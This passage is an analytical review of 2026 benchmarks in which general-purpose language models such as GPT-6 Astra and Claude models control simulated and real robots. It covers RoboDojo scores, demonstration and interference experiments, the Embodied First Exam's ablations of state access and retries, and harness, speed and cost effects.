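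Generalist AI likens this quick learning to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If that is right, the result supports the coverage explanation, because the main training would already have supplied most of each skill. It would also be unclear how new the tasks were. The company says it chose them without regard to what was in its training data. For a task that involved sweeping a block into a bowl, it searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes and found nothing very similar, but such a search can miss a similar movement described in other words.

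Generalist AI also gives no success rate to compare with the 59%, either for the same ten tasks without a demonstration or with a demonstration of something else. A policy could succeed without using the demonstration by doing whatever the scene usually calls for, such as unzipping a zipped pouch. An outside group could check this by showing the model two different tasks with the same objects and seeing whether its behavior changed.

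Generalist AI's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding Robots that the results eased a worry that all the generalization in such systems came from language models. In one of the company's examples, a robot removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl before putting a block inside, without being told to remove it. The next day, according to the same publication, the independent evaluator Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, could also put a block in a paper-covered bowl while controlling a robot directly. It took seven minutes, while a specialized model took seven seconds. This difference in speed is clearer evidence for the value of physical data than moving the paper, which is weak evidence because a general-purpose model could do it too.

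## GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo: a general model moving the robot directly

Claude Opus 5 was slow to put the block in the covered bowl, but it chose the robot's movements itself. Until recently, many researchers expected language models to plan and leave the movement to other software. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), a short essay from MIT, gives three reasons for that view: the models responded too slowly, had poor spatial intelligence, and understood too little about physical cause and effect. The first is an interface problem, while the other two could come from gaps in training or from a deeper limit.

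### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models by giving them direct control of a simulated arm on 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then output seven numbers that set the next movement. Each model had 200 attempts. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and several models never succeeded. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86% on LIBERO, according to Understanding Robots.

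Despite their low scores, newer models reached and grasped the right object more often before something went wrong. Extra reasoning made little difference to the Claude models, but a simple tool helped much more. Berman and colleagues added a cursor that the model could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which show distances across the whole image, barely helped. Some of the failures therefore came from how the model received distances, which supports the interface explanation.

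In *CaP-X*, models did better with written descriptions than with camera images. Berman and colleagues also tried replacing images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, so trouble with images may have been a weakness of particular generations of models.

### How Astra controls the arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. That month, Zhang and colleagues tested it on all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot.

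At each turn, Astra receives one image from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the gripper positions and joint angles. It answers with a target that can set up to seven values for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. For example, if Astra specifies only that the right gripper should drop to a height of 0.8 meters, everything else stays where it is.

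Fixed software then checks the target, calculates a path for the joints and moves the arm. If the arm can't reach the target, Astra gets an error message and the robot doesn't move. Otherwise, the next observation includes the distance between the target and the gripper's final position. Astra has no ready-made command for picking up or placing an object, no depth sensor and no list of object positions. It can make up to 100 calls per attempt, and there is a separate limit on how long the robot can move. It keeps all the earlier text but only the two most recent sets of images.

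For this kind of test, Zhang and colleagues require that no trained movement policy come between the language model and the robot, and that the evaluators not fine-tune the model for the test. These conditions do not cover what OpenAI did before it released Astra.

Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials (22.48%), just ahead of DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot-trained policies (19.34%). With the same tools and instructions as Astra, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88%. DeepSeek-Flash, which had only 420 trials, scored 1.92%. Both models used Astra's interface and almost always failed, so the interface alone can't explain Astra's result.

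Another evaluator, Robocurve, saw a similar jump. Jay Chooi, a co-founder, told Understanding Robots that Claude Fable 5 succeeded at putting a block in a bowl 5% of the time, while Astra succeeded 95% of the time.

### Strong on instructions, weak on precision

RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five categories and weights the categories equally in the average. The table compares Astra with the two highest-ranked robot-trained policies.

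| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 1.58% |
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 12.83% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 7.33% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 14.88% |

Astra ranks first because of its results on open-ended tasks, in which a sentence or picture specifies what the robot should do. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%. On precision tasks, such as inserting a key or plugging in a charger, GalaxeaVLA succeeded about five times as often as Astra.

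Results on individual tasks are even further apart.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| push_T (push a T-shaped block) | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| arrange_largest_number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| solve_equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| insert_tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| build_tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| make_kong (a move in mahjong) | 0.0% | 90.0% |

In make_kong, the robot has to use the tile that matches the one its opponent played. Zhang and colleagues show a run in which Astra picked out the correct tile, but it never completed the task or earned partial credit in 50 attempts. In build_tower, it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. In a conveyor-belt task, it closed the gripper after the object had moved on.

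Pushing a block involves contact throughout, so the result on push_T doesn't fit a simple division between reasoning and physical contact. The difference may be how easily the robot can recover from a mistake, since it can correct a bad push with another push but needs much longer to rebuild a collapsed tower. Astra's pauses between movements also matter less when the block stays still.

### What each side was given

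The comparison with the robot-trained policies was unequal. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a description of each task from RoboDojo's wiki, including the stages at which an attempt earns points. They took the robot-trained policies' scores from the public leaderboard and did not rerun those policies with the descriptions.

Astra used at least some of the information in the task descriptions. One description requires the robot to lift the object at least 10 centimeters. During a successful attempt, Astra wrote that it would lift a pair of scissors "more than 10 cm above their starting height". A person watching the scene would have no reason to choose that height. But GPT-5.5 received the same text and still failed, so the descriptions can't explain the jump between the two OpenAI models.

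The robot-trained policies also had an advantage. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026) notes that the version of π0.5 released for RoboDojo had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks. Because the two sides were prepared so differently, a lead of three percentage points means little. The contrast between categories is too large to dismiss in the same way, and is more useful for explaining the failures.

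Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) report a similar overall score in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, where Astra succeeded 26.92% of the time on RoboDojo with different software around the model. Their harness let the model retrieve images from earlier in the attempt, which Zhang and colleagues' harness did not.

### One demonstration

If Astra failed because it didn't know how to perform a task, a demonstration might help. Zhang and colleagues gave it one successful demonstration for each of 34 tasks, recorded with the objects in a different arrangement. They compared the results with Astra's earlier attempts at the same 340 scenes.

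| What Astra received | Successes in 340 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 78 | 22.9% |
| Images with gripper positions | 61 | 17.9% |
| A written description of the movements | 44 | 12.9% |

With the images, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so the drop may not be real. With the written description, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, a split that chance would produce much less often. Neither version helped much on the hardest tasks. Fifteen of the 34 tasks had no successes in the original runs, and with the images the model succeeded in 2 of 150 attempts at them.

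Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the scene in the demonstration. They also suggest that an example adds little when the model understands the task but lacks precision. The experiment can't separate these possibilities from the effects of a longer prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could learn simple strategies from demonstrations, so the choice of task or format may also matter.

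GEN-1.5 did better than Astra after one demonstration, though on different tasks. The two results would be consistent if Generalist AI is right that a demonstration mainly helps a model with movements it has almost learned, and if there are few such movements for Astra.

### Correcting movements during an attempt

Astra did better at using feedback from its own movements. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes where Astra had picked up the right object, then interfered with what it saw or how the robot moved.

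| Interference | Successes in 8 scenes |
|---|---|
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Signs of all coordinates reversed | 4 |
| Random error added to every movement, averaging 10 centimeters | 3 |
| Right wrist camera only | 3 |

In one attempt with reversed coordinates, Astra moved toward the scissors, checked the wrist camera image and noted that it had confused forward and back. It eventually picked up the scissors. The policies in LIBERO-PRO that closed the gripper on empty air did not correct their mistake in this way.

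The test has only eight scenes per row, and no robot-trained policy faced the same interference. The description of Astra's movement tool also listed the reversed limits, which gave Astra a hint about the reversed coordinates. Even so, the runs show that Astra could use what it observed after one movement to choose a better one, which SayCan's language model could not do.

### Adding a robot-trained policy

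In July, language models had mostly supervised policies trained on robot data poorly. Berman and colleagues let each model accept, edit or replace the movements that MolmoAct proposed, and every combination did worse on LIBERO than MolmoAct alone. Performance dropped more with Mythos Preview than with some older models because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

Astra did better in this role. The Galbot team paired it with π0.5 on ten RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each. Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% with π0.5's proposals. Published results for π0.5 alone, weighted to match these tasks, give a success rate of 15.67%. In the paired runs, Astra left 85.6% of the steps to π0.5.

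The partial-credit scores show what each part contributed.

| Task (score out of 100) | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 12 | 64 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 36 | 100 |
| Make a kong in mahjong | 0 | 40 |
| Classify objects | 100 | 71 |
| Classify objects by spoken-style instruction | 60 | 38 |

The policy helped with towers and bottles but hindered classification. The gains seem to support the coverage explanation, because π0.5 was trained on robot recordings and supplied what Astra lacked, but part of the improvement might have come from π0.5's smoother command interface rather than from robot data. π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 closely spaced joint positions, while Astra working alone has to specify each short movement separately.

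Results on a second benchmark, RoboLab, limit the conclusion further. Its tasks mostly involve picking up and placing objects with one arm, and π0.5 had not been trained on them. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with π0.5's proposals, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 18. π0.5's robot training therefore did not help Astra on simple tasks that π0.5 had not practiced, and a general-purpose model could already do ordinary picking and placing without it.

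Tasks using hands with fingers were harder. On ten tasks with simulated hands, the average partial-credit score was 16.6 for Astra alone, 44.2 for a version of π0.5 trained on 1,000 demonstrations of those tasks, and 61.6 for the two together. Astra often failed at the start because it closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted it with only two fingers.

### Precise movement and real robots

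Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-GeoMotion to test movement separately from understanding. Its instructions are easy to interpret, but its tasks require exact alignment or a combination of moving and turning. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, an existing benchmark for two-armed robots, so the movement a task requires can matter a great deal even when the language is simple.

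On real robots, the same group found that Astra reliably completed basic picking and placing but succeeded only 40% of the time overall, and on some tasks not at all. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests early because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was injured. They kept records of 33 attempts, one of which fully succeeded. This sample was selected, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate, but it is consistent with their impression that Astra interpreted tasks more reliably than it carried them out.

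These failures don't show that Astra lacks an understanding of contact, because the movement tool may be unable to express some actions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A robot screwing in a bolt has to keep adjusting its force, and a model that can only specify the next position can't command those adjustments. Astra also had no depth sensor, so it had to judge distances from ordinary images, a task the cursor had made easier for Mythos Preview.

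An experiment with a simulated piano shows how much the choice of interface can matter. Instead of choosing each movement, Astra wrote a program that sent commands to 45 joints in two robotic hands every 0.05 seconds. On a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program scored 0.902 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing notes. Recorded actions from a policy trained specifically for the piece scored 0.886 in the same set-up. The program also scored 0.903 on a C major scale that was new to it, but only 0.556 on a D major scale.

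Astra had 32 practice attempts before the final one, and after each it received a list of the keys that had sounded. On a more difficult excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, it scored only 0.599 after 150 attempts. So Astra can coordinate two hands in some conditions, and its failures to do so on RoboDojo are due to the test conditions as well as the model. The next section covers tests in which the model has fuller information and can start over.

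### A simulated humanoid in November

By late November, the strongest results came from models that could write and run code while controlling a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes tests with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a toy piano, making a chess move, watering plants and loading a washing machine.

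Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. An episode earned 100 points for full success and fewer for partial progress.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Fully successful episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

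GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores on the toy piano and abacus tasks, and on fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

The failures are hard to attribute to a single cause. The hands can't be the whole problem, because they also fitted the part onto the cart. Soft cloth can't fully explain the failures either, because the dishes were rigid and the September version of Astra had earned a higher partial-credit score for folding clothes on RoboDojo than any of the four leading robot-trained policies. Loading a machine requires a secure grasp and then a reach into an enclosed space, where the arm can hit the door or the drum. Astra had trouble with both kinds of movement in earlier tests, but Artificial Analysis would have to vary the grasp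 and the opening separately to show which caused the failures.

In July, no model that Berman and colleagues tested could get a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor, either by controlling the joints directly or by writing a program. In November, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The tests used different tasks and interfaces, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the models improved. The Galbot team's tests suggest that detailed whole-body control was still difficult in September. When Astra generated reference motions for a robot crossing an obstacle course, it failed in all five attempts, although its stability improved from one attempt to the next.

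### Speed and cost

Language models are still far too slow for tasks in which the robot can't wait. In one of the Galbot team's walking tests, 30 seconds of movement took 250 model calls, which averaged 39.86 seconds each, or more than two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused during each call. Outside a simulator, the robot would have fallen over almost at once.

That average comes from a demanding test and shouldn't be taken as typical for an arm. For earlier models, Berman and colleagues give rough figures of 5 to 15 seconds for a turn with images and no reasoning, and 15 to 60 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with high reasoning effort. Direct control of a legged robot's joints would need about 83 commands per second. An arm fixed to a table can hold still between commands, so slow responses make a task take longer but don't necessarily cause a failure, unless something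 else in the scene is moving.

In 50 attempts at RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot team counted 1.132 billion tokens for Astra alone and 624.8 million for Astra with the π0.5 policy, or about 87 million and 26 million per success. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed standard prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Multiplying 87 by $10 would not give the cost of a success for Astra alone, because much of the input repeats earlier turns and OpenAI charges a separate rate for stored input.

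*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells evaluations, directly estimates the cost for real robots. It reports that in November the top language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. Those totals evidently include failed attempts, so a single attempt would take about 3 minutes and $12. Playground projects that the top system could complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at about that price, if the pace since September continues. Three months of results are a weak basis for that forecast.

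Roboticists interviewed by Understanding Robots disagreed about what the delays mean in the long run. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, which would probably still need a small local model in case the connection failed. Isola expects that the delay and reliability problems can be overcome, and points out that a model running in a data center could control many kinds of existing robots without new hardware.

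### What Astra learned from

Astra's uneven scores seem to fit the coverage explanation. Web text and images contain a lot about numbers, names and everyday objects, but much less about how hard to push a tube into a rack. Astra did well on tasks that needed only the first kind of knowledge and badly on tasks that needed the second. The robot-trained policies had the opposite strengths.

This inference depends on what Astra's training data contained, which outsiders don't know. In its launch post, OpenAI credits the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions training aimed at professional work. It doesn't say there whether the data included recordings of robots, practice in simulators or other material about movement in space. A launch post is not a full account of a model's training, so the omission is no evidence that OpenAI left such data out.

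At least three changes could therefore explain the jump from 0.88% with GPT-5.5 to 22.48% with Astra, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the RoboDojo scores alone. The newer model may be larger or have been trained with more computing power. It may have seen more data about robots or three-dimensional space. Or OpenAI may have found a training method that makes better use of the same kind of data.

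The training data that helped Astra control a robot could have come from other kinds of tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra scored 95.9%, compared with 83.3% for Sol. Practice at locating exact points in an image or building 3D objects might help a model place a gripper. The scores show that these related skills improved in the same model, but not that they carried over to robot control.

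Understanding Robots argues that Astra's public demonstrations included tasks that were almost certainly not in its training data. Even if that is right, it shows only that Astra hadn't memorized those particular tasks. π0.5 also handled homes it had never seen, after training on recordings from about 100 others. Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule out that Astra's training included material related to RoboDojo itself.

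Playground offers more specific evidence of robot training, but for the November models. It compared 21 language models' ratings on robot tasks with their scores on coding tests, because these models often control robots by writing code. Models that score higher on coding usually have higher robot ratings. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points above what its coding scores predicted, or about nine times the expected odds of outscoring a rival. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70.

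Playground believes that companies have begun to fine-tune their models for controlling robots, but acknowledges that its public results aren't enough to identify the cause. An improvement in spatial skill that coding tests don't measure would produce the same pattern. The evidence also provides little information about the September jump, because Playground based its prediction on models released before October, including the first version of Astra.

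If OpenAI did train Astra on large amounts of robot data, its success is another example of the approach behind RT-2 and π0.5, with a much larger model. If OpenAI used no robot data, then a general-purpose model can learn a good deal of manipulation from other sources, and the claim that language models can't control a robot without physical training is wrong, at least for simple tasks. Neither possibility explains the poor precision scores, which could come from thin coverage in the training data, the limits of the movement tool or something more fundamental. Playground reports that the leading system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in the three months after August, so the weakness was already shrinking. A developer could narrow down the explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot recordings and one without, and testing both through the RoboDojo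 interface.

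## The Embodied First Exam: what changes when the agent sees the full state and can retry

Astra's RoboDojo scores show that it struggled with precise work, but not why. It may have misjudged where an object was, moved badly toward the right place, or made a mistake that another try would have fixed. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these causes by running the same simulated tasks under different rules. The starting scene and the definition of success stay the same, so if a model does better, the rule change is the likely cause.

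### One task, three sets of rules

The exam has 1,156 tasks for 47 robots, including arms, humanoids and drones. The main results cover 456 harder "core" tasks, such as threading a rope through holes in a wall or carrying groceries to a fridge. Wang and colleagues left out tasks they judged easy and tasks that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved in a trial run, unless a task's creators asked to keep it.

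| | Sensors only | Real time | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can observe | Camera images, depth and joint readings | The same | Everything in the simulator |
| Restarts | None for most tasks | None for most tasks | Unlimited |
| While the agent thinks | The simulation waits | The simulation keeps running | The agent controls the simulation |
| Core tasks with this version | 456 | 54 | 391 |

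The researchers call these settings Standard, Realtime and Privileged. In every setting, the agent decides whether to issue movements one at a time, write a program or train a policy. Each agent had one attempt per test, with a time limit of 30 minutes to four hours, depending on the task.

The grading software checks the simulated scene, and the agent can't change that software, so it can't pass by claiming it has finished. With full access, the agent experiments in its own copy of the simulator and then usually submits a list of robot movements, which the grading software replays in a fresh copy. Editing an object's position in the agent's copy would therefore not affect the grade.

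Each of the eight agents was a model in a particular harness.

| Agent | Full access | Sensors only | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 77.5% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 59.3% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity CLI | 42.7% | 24.1% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro, Claude Code | 37.6% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Antigravity CLI | 23.8% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
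| Qwen3.8 Max, Claude Code | 9.5% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 16.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, Claude Code | 9.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The columns cover different numbers of tasks, so the fairest comparison uses the 391 tasks that have both a full-access and a sensors-only version. Astra solved 303 of them (77%) with full access and 116 (30%) with sensors only. With sensors only, it failed 191 tasks that it had solved with full access and solved 4 that it had failed with full access.

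Full access lets an agent experiment on the simulation and read its code, as well as see its full state. In a ball-dribbling task, Gemini 4 Argon saved the exact state of the simulation and tried out kicks in eight parallel copies. In a calligraphy task, Astra read the code that determines how the simulated brush makes a stroke, then wrote a program to reproduce it. Physical environments have no source code to read, so the 77% is closer to an upper limit on how Astra would do on a real robot than to a forecast.

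### Adding the state and the retries separately

To find out which advantages mattered most, Wang and colleagues gave Astra two of them in the ordinary setting. One was a query that returned every object's exact position, orientation, size and speed. The other was unlimited restarts and the ability to save the simulation at any point and return to it.

| What Astra had | All 391 tasks | The 50 real-time tests among them |
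|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensors and rules (baseline) | 28% | 30% |
| Exact object state | 45% | 38% |
| Restarts and saved states | 53% | 64% |
| Both | 68% | 80% |
| Full access to the same tasks | 77% | 84% |

The baseline here is 28% rather than 30% because these runs used each task's default test, which for 50 of the 391 tasks is the harder, real-time version. The 30% comes from tests in which the simulation always waited for Astra.

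The gap between the baseline and full access is 49 percentage points. Giving the agent the exact state closed 17 of those points, allowing retries closed 25, and doing both closed 40. The remaining 9 may come partly from other advantages of full access, such as advancing the simulation in very small steps or calling ready-made planning functions. Fu and colleagues had also compared exact with sensed positions in *CaP-X*, but their models could not reset the scene.

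Astra relied heavily on the saved states. Of its 206 successes with retries, only 14% needed no restart, while about two-thirds were attempts resumed from a saved state. If it dropped a rope at the fourth hole, it could go back to the moment before the drop without threading the first three again. In the retry formula from the section on Inner Monologue, saved states make every failure reversible. The study didn't test restarts without saved states, which would be closer to what a real robot can do.

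### Where exact positions did not help

Wang and colleagues divided most of the core tasks into stages. Putting a tomato in a closed fridge, for example, means opening the fridge, putting the tomato in and closing the fridge. They called a stage precise if it needed a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object. A coarse stage only required actions such as grasping an object, putting it in a container or opening a door.

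For the sensors-only tests that Astra had failed at baseline, they then counted how many it solved in each of the other runs. Astra would solve some of these tests on any second attempt, so they needed a comparison run without added help. The closest they had was a run that differed from baseline only in hiding the signal that told Astra when it had succeeded.

| What Astra had in the new run | Solved, of 91 precise failures | Solved, of 97 coarse failures |
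|---|---|---|
| No added help | 19% | 14% |
| Exact object state | 21% | 34% |
| Restarts and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |
| Full access | 73% | 60% |

At coarse stages, giving Astra the exact positions of objects more than doubled the share of failures it solved. At precise stages, Astra solved about two more failures with this information than without added help, and about 16 more with retries. Of the 22 precise-stage failures that Astra solved with only one of the two kinds of help, it solved 18 with retries, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

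Astra may be poor at predicting contact. Given exact positions, it knows where a key and a lock are, but not whether the key will turn in the gripper when it touches the lock. Astra could find that out by trying, watching what happens and adjusting. The exact state also helped more when Astra could retry, in which case it raised the share solved from 36% to 47%. This would make sense if knowing an object's position helps mainly after an agent has seen how the object behaves.

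But retries could help without any learning. If each new attempt at a precise failure had an independent 19% chance of success, three attempts would solve 1 − 0.81³, or 47%, of the failures. The real figure would be lower, because some tasks are much harder than others and a few may be hopeless. Even so, luck could account for much of the 36%. To show learning, the researchers would need to check whether Astra's later attempts came closer to succeeding than its earlier ones.

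A small demonstration on a physical arm hints at this. The arm guided a metal loop along a bent wire, and a trial ended if the loop touched the wire. Over eight trials, Astra's average progress along the wire rose from 65.0% in the first four to 93.8% in the last four, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 35.0% to 62.5%. Each agent completed only one series, so the improvement could be due to chance.

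Missing information may also explain more of the failures on precise tasks than the table suggests. The state query left out goal markers and each object's detailed shape, its friction and the forces on it. These facts matter more when fitting a part than when dropping an apple into a bin, and an agent with full access could often find them in the simulator. Poor control is another possibility, since an agent can know the right position and still fail to reach it.

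The two groups also contain different kinds of tasks. Most of the precise failures involved athletics, tools or ropes, while 38 of the 97 coarse failures came from a single set of household tasks. Leaving out any one set of tasks did not reverse the comparisons, so it is less likely that one unusual set produced the result.

### Fitting the guard on a fan

One agent's failure at one task shows how hard these causes are to separate. A robotic hand has to press the front guard of a fan onto the rear guard and close four clips. With full access, Claude Opus 5.5 closed the two lower clips, seated the guard and closed the upper clips. With sensors only, it held the guard at 36 to 39 degrees to the fan's axis, but the fit allows no more than 5. When it pushed harder, the whole fan moved, and the attempt ended.

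The model that labeled this failure attributed it to a wrong estimate of how the guard sat in the hand, which would mean Opus lacked information. Astra failed the same test differently. It seated the guard twice, but each time the guard came off as the hand withdrew its fingers. Astra could not have predicted from the guard's exact angle alone that letting go would dislodge it.

### Different agents, the same obstacle

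When two of the three strongest agents failed the same sensors-only test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average. The estimated rate by chance was 31%, allowing for early stages failing more often.

In one test, the robot has to catch a thrown ball in a cup, pour it into a slot and catch it again after it rebounds. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch and missed the second. Four hit the slot or the ramp with the cup, two never got the ball out of the cup, and Opus still had its cup too high when the ball arrived. Opus reported that the ball could be caught for only about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds after leaving the cup, and that straightening the cup took about 1.4 seconds.

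With full access, Astra, Opus and Kimi completed the whole task. The second catch was therefore difficult, but these agents could get past it when they had more information and more tries. This result is a reason for caution about SIMMER's argument that similar failures across models suggest a fundamental limit.

For 57% of tasks, agents most often failed at the same stage with full access as with sensors only, compared with 9% expected by chance. These figures exclude tasks where the most common failure in both settings was at the first stage. This suggests that missing information was not the only obstacle. But the five weaker agents accounted for about three-quarters of the full-access failures, so the pattern is weaker evidence about Astra.

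### With the clock running

The exam also measures how much Astra's slow responses reduce its score, using 54 tasks that have both a paused and a real-time version. Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused for its responses and 17 in real time. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15 to 5 and Opus from 10 to 4. The simulator couldn't run some tasks at full speed, so even their real-time versions gave the agents extra time.

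Agents handled real-time tasks by writing programs. In a sample of attempts, 97% of those in real time used a program. In 61% of the attempts with only sensors, the agent issued one short movement or sequence at a time and looked at the result before choosing the next. Astra was too slow to return badminton shots itself, so it used a program that tracked the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. Astra read the program's logs and revised it whenever play stopped, and won the match 11–4.

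This way of working may explain why retries mattered so much in the real-time tests. They raised Astra's success rate from 30% to 64%, while the exact state raised it only to 38%. When a program swings too late, correcting it and trying another serve helps more than a better estimate of where the shuttlecock was. With only 50 tests, the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

### The same model in another harness

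Astra solved 34% of the sensors-only tests in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same tasks, time limits and reasoning effort. The harness made much less difference to Opus, which solved 26% in Codex and 25% in Claude Code. Gemini did better in Codex (29%) than in Google's own Antigravity CLI (24%), perhaps partly because Antigravity ends the session when a content filter blocks one of the model's replies.

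A model needs an adapter to run in another company's harness, and the adapter may have caused some of Astra's 12-point loss. Either way, the loss came from the software around the model, not from its knowledge of objects or movement.

In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports that Robocurve found a larger effect on physical arms. Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then kept the model the same but added tools that let it adjust the arm's speed and send several commands from a single reply. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72, though ten attempts are a small sample.

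### Training a team to play soccer

In the exam's soccer match, an agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint against a team that uses a learned policy, so it must first get its robots to walk. One version of the task provides a graphics processor, a reinforcement-learning library, copies of the match for practice, and instructions with an example of how to train a walking policy. The other version provides none of these.

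| Sensors-only and real-time matches | Attempts | Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| With training tools | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| Without training tools | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All four wins came from trained policies. With the tools, Astra trained its robots to walk and control the ball, added tactics by hand and won one match 10–8. Without them, it wrote the walking movements itself and lost 3–13, and its robots fell 59 times.

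Agents with full access also won five matches, three of them without the training tools. In each case, they reused the network that controlled how their opponents walked, so every win depended on a trained walking policy.

Since the two versions differ in equipment, software and instructions, the result can't show which of these the agents needed. It also comes from only one task, and most of the trained teams still lost. But it fits the coverage explanation. The language models seem to have lacked the detailed experience of balance needed to write a good gait, and some obtained it by running the practice themselves, without any change to their own weights.

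### How much each explanation accounts for

The missing-information explanation has the clearest support, because Astra improved from 28% to 45% once it could look up the state of the objects. Most of the improvement was at coarse stages. The harness comparison and Robocurve's bottle results support the interface explanation just as directly.

The exam can't test the coverage explanation in the same way, since Wang and colleagues didn't change any language model's training data. If Astra used its retries to learn how a rope slips or a part catches, more of that experience in training might have made the retries unnecessary. If it mostly got lucky, the results provide little evidence about coverage.

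With full access, Astra solved 73% of its precise failures, so it can produce the necessary movements. This is strong evidence against a general inability to manipulate objects, but weaker evidence that Astra can foresee contact, because an agent with full access can search for a movement that works. In a sample of 549 full-access programs, 114 searched over many episodes. The results are therefore still consistent with the narrower claim that language models cannot predict contact well without trying it.

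The tasks that Astra failed with full access also don't reveal a limit by themselves. In one, it had to assemble a piece of IKEA furniture with a hex key that turned only 120 degrees at a time. The first bolt took 40 minutes, and the second was still 3.7 millimeters short when the three-hour limit ran out. Astra apparently knew what to do but worked too slowly. Of the 1,156 tasks in the full set, 392 have no complete or partial reference solution, so some may be impossible under the exam's rules.

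### How far the results reach

All of the exam's results come from simulations, except those for the wire game. Each agent had one attempt per test, so some of the differences between agents, and between runs of the same agent, are due to chance. The controlled runs used only Astra, and other models might benefit more from the exact state or less from retries.

Language models wrote the failure labels behind the precision result. GPT-6.1 Sol labeled most attempts from replay videos and logs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the rest and reviewed them all. They often couldn't tell a wrong estimate of an object's position from a wrong movement, and for 47% of failures they gave the cause only as "control". Sol is in the same family as Astra, which could bias comparisons between Astra and its rivals but matters less when Astra is compared with itself.

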